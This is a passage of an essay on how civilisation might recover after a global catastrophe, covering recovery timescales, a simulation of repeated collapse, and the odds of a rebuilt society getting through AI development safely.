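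Survivors would rarely need to start from the beginning. If they kept farming, rebuilding would take 3,000 years instead of 5,000. If they also kept states, writing and skilled crafts, it would take 500. And if an industrial economy survived anywhere, other regions could copy it. China cut the share of its workers in farming from about 80 percent to 25 percent in 50 years, largely by adopting technology that other countries already had. Whether recovery takes closer to 50 years or 5,000 depends mostly on how much survives and whether any region escapes, so a single estimate of recovery time isn't very informative.

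Jehn and Rodriguez disagree about which step would be hardest. Jehn thinks farming might well not come back, because people lived without it for most of the last 200,000 years. Rodriguez expects it to return within years, because several regions took it up independently once the climate was stable. Her argument seems stronger to me as long as the climate stays suitable. The first farmers had only wild plants, whereas survivors would have wheat, rice and maize already bred for thousands of years.

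Both are less sure about whether society would industrialize again. Jehn thinks it would likely recover to a pre-industrial level within a few thousand years, but calls anything beyond that "quite uncertain".

### A simulation of repeated collapse

A rebuilt society could collapse again. Blanco, Haqq-Misra and Profitiliotis (2026), in *Projections of Earth's Technosphere*, simulated this for ten imagined 1,000-year futures. Each year, technology grows and a stock of resources shrinks, both by fixed amounts, until society collapses, either because the stock runs out or because a random disaster strikes. Growth and resource use then stop for a set number of years, after which part of the original stock returns and growth resumes.

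In seven of the ten futures, society collapsed in all 200 runs. Measured by the share of time society was active, the worst future was "Living with the Land", at 38 percent. Society there starts with 600 units of resources and uses 2.5 a year, so it collapses after 240 years. It stays inactive for 100 years, and then a tenth of the original stock returns. Those 60 units last 24 years, and the cycle repeats. Over 1,000 years, society is active for 240 + 6 × 24 = 384 years.

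Blanco and colleagues found that the two settings that usually mattered most were how fast society uses its resources and how much of the resource stock returns after a collapse. In "Living with the Land", if 80 percent of the stock returned instead of 10 percent, society would be active about 70 percent of the time. The yearly chance of a random disaster mattered most in only one future, a high-technology society where that chance was already high. They conclude that saving resources may be at least as important as preventing existential disasters.

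That conclusion follows largely from how they built the model. Two of the three most stable futures use no resources and face no random disasters, so they cannot collapse. "Living with the Land" is meant to be a low-impact society but has the highest rate of resource use of the ten futures. Blanco and colleagues also assume that centralised governments restart society faster than oligarchies, and they state that these recovery settings are not based on observation.

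The simulation can't show whether a society would recover, because every collapse ends after the set delay. It also can't show the value of preserving knowledge. Blanco and colleagues recommend seed vaults and collections of essential know-how, but technology in their equations doesn't affect how fast resources shrink, how much of them returns or when society collapses. This is why they report that the share of technology that survives a collapse makes no real difference to the results.

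AI appears only as one possible cause of the random disasters, which are equally likely each year whether society is advanced or has barely restarted. But a society without computers could not lose control of an AI system, so this danger would return only when people could build such systems again.

### Facing AI a second time

*Modelling civilisation beyond a catastrophe* argues that most writing on recovery stops too early, at the return of industry. A rebuilt society would again enter a "time of perils", in which it could build technology able to destroy it but would have no independent settlements beyond Earth. On this view, the chance of getting through that period, possibly after several collapses, is what matters.

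Survivors might decide never to build AI again. Rodriguez doubts that people could give up technology in general, because every group would have to refuse it for centuries while others gained from using it. Even narrow bans have had gaps. After most countries banned lasers that blind people permanently, manufacturers developed ones that blind them temporarily. A ban on AI alone would be easier to maintain than a ban on industry, since advanced chips require rare and conspicuous factories. But people who used old books to rebuild would also learn from them that AI was possible and what it could do.

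Memory of the catastrophe might make people more careful, but it would have faded by the time they could build AI again. If rebuilding took 500 years, about twenty generations would separate the survivors from the engineers who needed the warning. Blanco and colleagues mention research on how to mark nuclear waste sites so that people in the distant future will understand the danger. A warning about AI would be harder to write, because its writers would have to explain a mistake that readers had not yet come close to making.

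In his chapter on recovery in Routledge's *How Worlds Collapse* (2023), Haydn Belfield considers both extinction and a permanent failure to recover unlikely after a collapse, though he does not rule them out. He thinks a more important question is which political and ethical systems would dominate the recovered world, since they could be much worse than today's.

One worry is that surviving weapons could determine who governs the recovery. In his Aeon essay, Kemp notes that the Soviet Union had 39,000 nuclear weapons and 1.5 million kilograms of plutonium and highly enriched uranium when it fell. The states that replaced it could still guard most of this stockpile. After a deeper political collapse, whoever reached the weapons first could dominate their neighbours, much as Kemp thinks the rulers of early states did with bronze swords and axes. A government that began this way might rebuild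 industry quickly but be untrustworthy with AI.

An example with invented numbers shows how much can depend on this last stage. Suppose the survivors of an AI catastrophe have a 0.99 chance of avoiding extinction, then a 0.9 chance of regaining industry, then a 0.7 chance of getting through the development of AI safely. The chance of all three is 0.99 × 0.9 × 0.7, or about 0.62. If survival were certain, the total would rise only to 0.63. If regaining industry were certain, it would rise to 0.69, and if getting through AI development safely were certain, it would rise to 0.89. Removing the risk from the last stage helps most whenever that stage clearly has the lowest chance of success.

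The calculation that gives 0.62 counts every failure as final. If half of the failures with AI were further catastrophes that people could recover from, with the same chances each time, the long-run figure would rise to about 0.72. *Modelling civilisation beyond a catastrophe* warns that the chances probably would not stay the same. There might be coal left for the first rebuilt society but not for later ones, and phosphorus for fertiliser could run short by the second or third attempt. If resources allow only a few attempts, leaving more for later societies could do more good than helping the first one recover faster.

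A society that has had no catastrophe must also get through the development of AI. If its chance of doing so safely were also 0.7, the catastrophe would lower the long-run chance of success only from 0.7 to 0.62, in addition to causing all the deaths. If the rebuilt society were wiser and had a chance of 0.8, the long-run chance would be 0.71, slightly higher than without a catastrophe. If it had worse institutions and a chance of 0.5, the long-run chance would be 0.45. The estimates of survivors, libraries and coal do not help to choose between these numbers.

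The catastrophe itself would be some evidence for a lower chance of safety. Those who had guessed 0.7 beforehand should probably expect a second attempt to be harder than they had thought, unless people understood what had gone wrong and could still prevent it centuries later.
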